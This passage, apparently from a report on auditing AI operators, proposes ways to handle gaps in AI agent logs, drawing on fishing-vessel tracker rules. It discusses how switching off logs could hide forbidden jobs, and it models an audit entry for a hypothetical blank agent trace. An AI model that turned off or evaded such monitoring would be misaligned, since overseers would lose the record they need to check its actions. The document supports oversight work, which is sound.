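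Excusing every gap would reward companies for switching off the log to hide forbidden jobs. Suppose running such a job with the log on carries a 50% chance of a $1 million fine, or $500,000 on average. If gaps carry no penalty, the company saves money by switching off the log. Removing that advantage would require an expected penalty of at least $500,000 for the gap. If an honest company had to pay that much for each of 400 faults in a month, it would owe $200 million.

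Penalizing only the gaps that the company neither reported nor explained would be much fairer. If the company could account for all but four of the faults, it would pay $2 million. That is still a lot for four broken collectors, so the largest penalties should require further evidence of concealment.

Under the EU's fisheries rules, when a vessel's tracker fails, the master has to report the failure and keep sending positions, and the state has to investigate whether anyone tampered with the tracker. AI audits could divide the burden in roughly the same way, with the operator having to explain a gap and the auditor having to prove concealment. An operator that had a duty to keep the record and can't explain its absence has failed in that duty, whatever caused the gap.

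Counting unexplained chip-hours as the most strictly regulated use would also make the operator bear the consequences of the uncertainty, without anyone having to accuse it of hiding something.

### Reporting outages and keeping a fallback record

An auditor and an operator could write duties like those at sea into a contract without waiting for a new law. Nobody appears to have tested this for AI logs. The right-hand column shows one possible way to adapt the duties.

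| Duty at sea | Possible duty for an AI operator |
|---|---|
| The master reports a failed tracker and sends positions by hand | The operator reports a failed log and keeps a fallback, such as the gateway's log or a list of running jobs |
| The monitoring centre marks positions sent by hand | The operator marks entries that it reconstructed afterwards |
| The centre contacts the master after 12 silent hours | An outside monitor contacts the operator after a set number of missed heartbeats |
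| The vessel stays in port until its tracker works | Agents with access to sensitive systems start no new tasks until their log works |
| Repeated lapses lead to a check for tampering | Repeated outages lead to an inspection of the logging software and its settings |

The time limits would have to be much shorter for agents. A coding agent that makes 40 tool calls an hour could make 480 in the 12 hours that an EU monitoring centre may wait. Pausing an agent is usually easier than recalling a ship, so an operator could often stop work immediately, as Oathpost does under its fail-closed setting. An agent that keeps an essential service running may have to continue, and the fallback record matters most for such an agent.

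The operator's explanation should be easy to compare with others. WCPFC's *Updating vessel reporting status in VRST* describes a tool in which officials assign a status such as "in port", "outside the area" or "pending" to each vessel that has stopped reporting. The tool also keeps an auditable trail of their actions. A list for AI logs might include "no task", "planned maintenance", "collector fault" and "switched off for privacy". It should also include "unknown", so that nobody has to pick a false reason to close a case.

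The fallback record needs a fixed format too. In the Pacific, a position reported by hand includes the vessel's identity, the date and time, its coordinates and what it was doing, according to WCPFC's *Standards, Specifications and Procedures (SSP) for the Fishing Vessel Monitoring System (VMS)* (2026). The secretariat also gives member governments a current list of vessels that report by hand and how long each has done so. A similar list of failed logs would let an AI auditor see which outages had become permanent.

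### Recording a gap in an audit report

Zhao and colleagues advise auditors to agree on the decision rule with the operator before examining the records. Otherwise either side can choose a rule to suit the records. The auditor can then complete one entry for each important gap, in the order below. In the hypothetical example, Larkmoor explained the blank trace on day 11 only when asked.

| Step | Example: the blank trace on day 11 |
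|---|---|
| 1. State the claim, the records needed and who writes them | The agent took no forbidden action under version 2 of Larkmoor's agent policy from 02:00 to 08:00. Records: the trace (harness), the gateway's log (platform team) and the repository's history (outside code-hosting service) |
| 2. Describe the gap and why a record was due | Six hours without an entry. The harness sends no heartbeats, so it is unclear whether any entry was due |
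| 3. Give the operator's explanation, the evidence for it and when it came | "No task", given after the auditor asked. The ticket system lists no task for the agent |
| 4. List the other records checked and any gaps in them | The gateway's log and the repository's history contain nothing from the agent in those hours. Neither has a known gap |
| 5. Give the verdict and name the record that would settle it | Undecidable. A complete record of the agent's actions kept outside the harness would settle it |
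| 6. Report record-keeping failures separately, with any rule broken | The harness gives no sign that it is running. No rule required one |
| 7. Date the verdict and say what could change it | Day 35, after a five-day wait for late records. A late gateway entry would reopen the case |
| 8. Note related gaps | The schedule shows no job on 800 accelerators in the same six hours. They have their own entry |

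The summary should not restate the verdict as "no evidence of a violation". That would be true, but it would suggest that the auditor could have found such evidence if it existed. If the next audit is undecidable for the same reason, Larkmoor will have a weaker excuse, because it will have known for months which record was missing.
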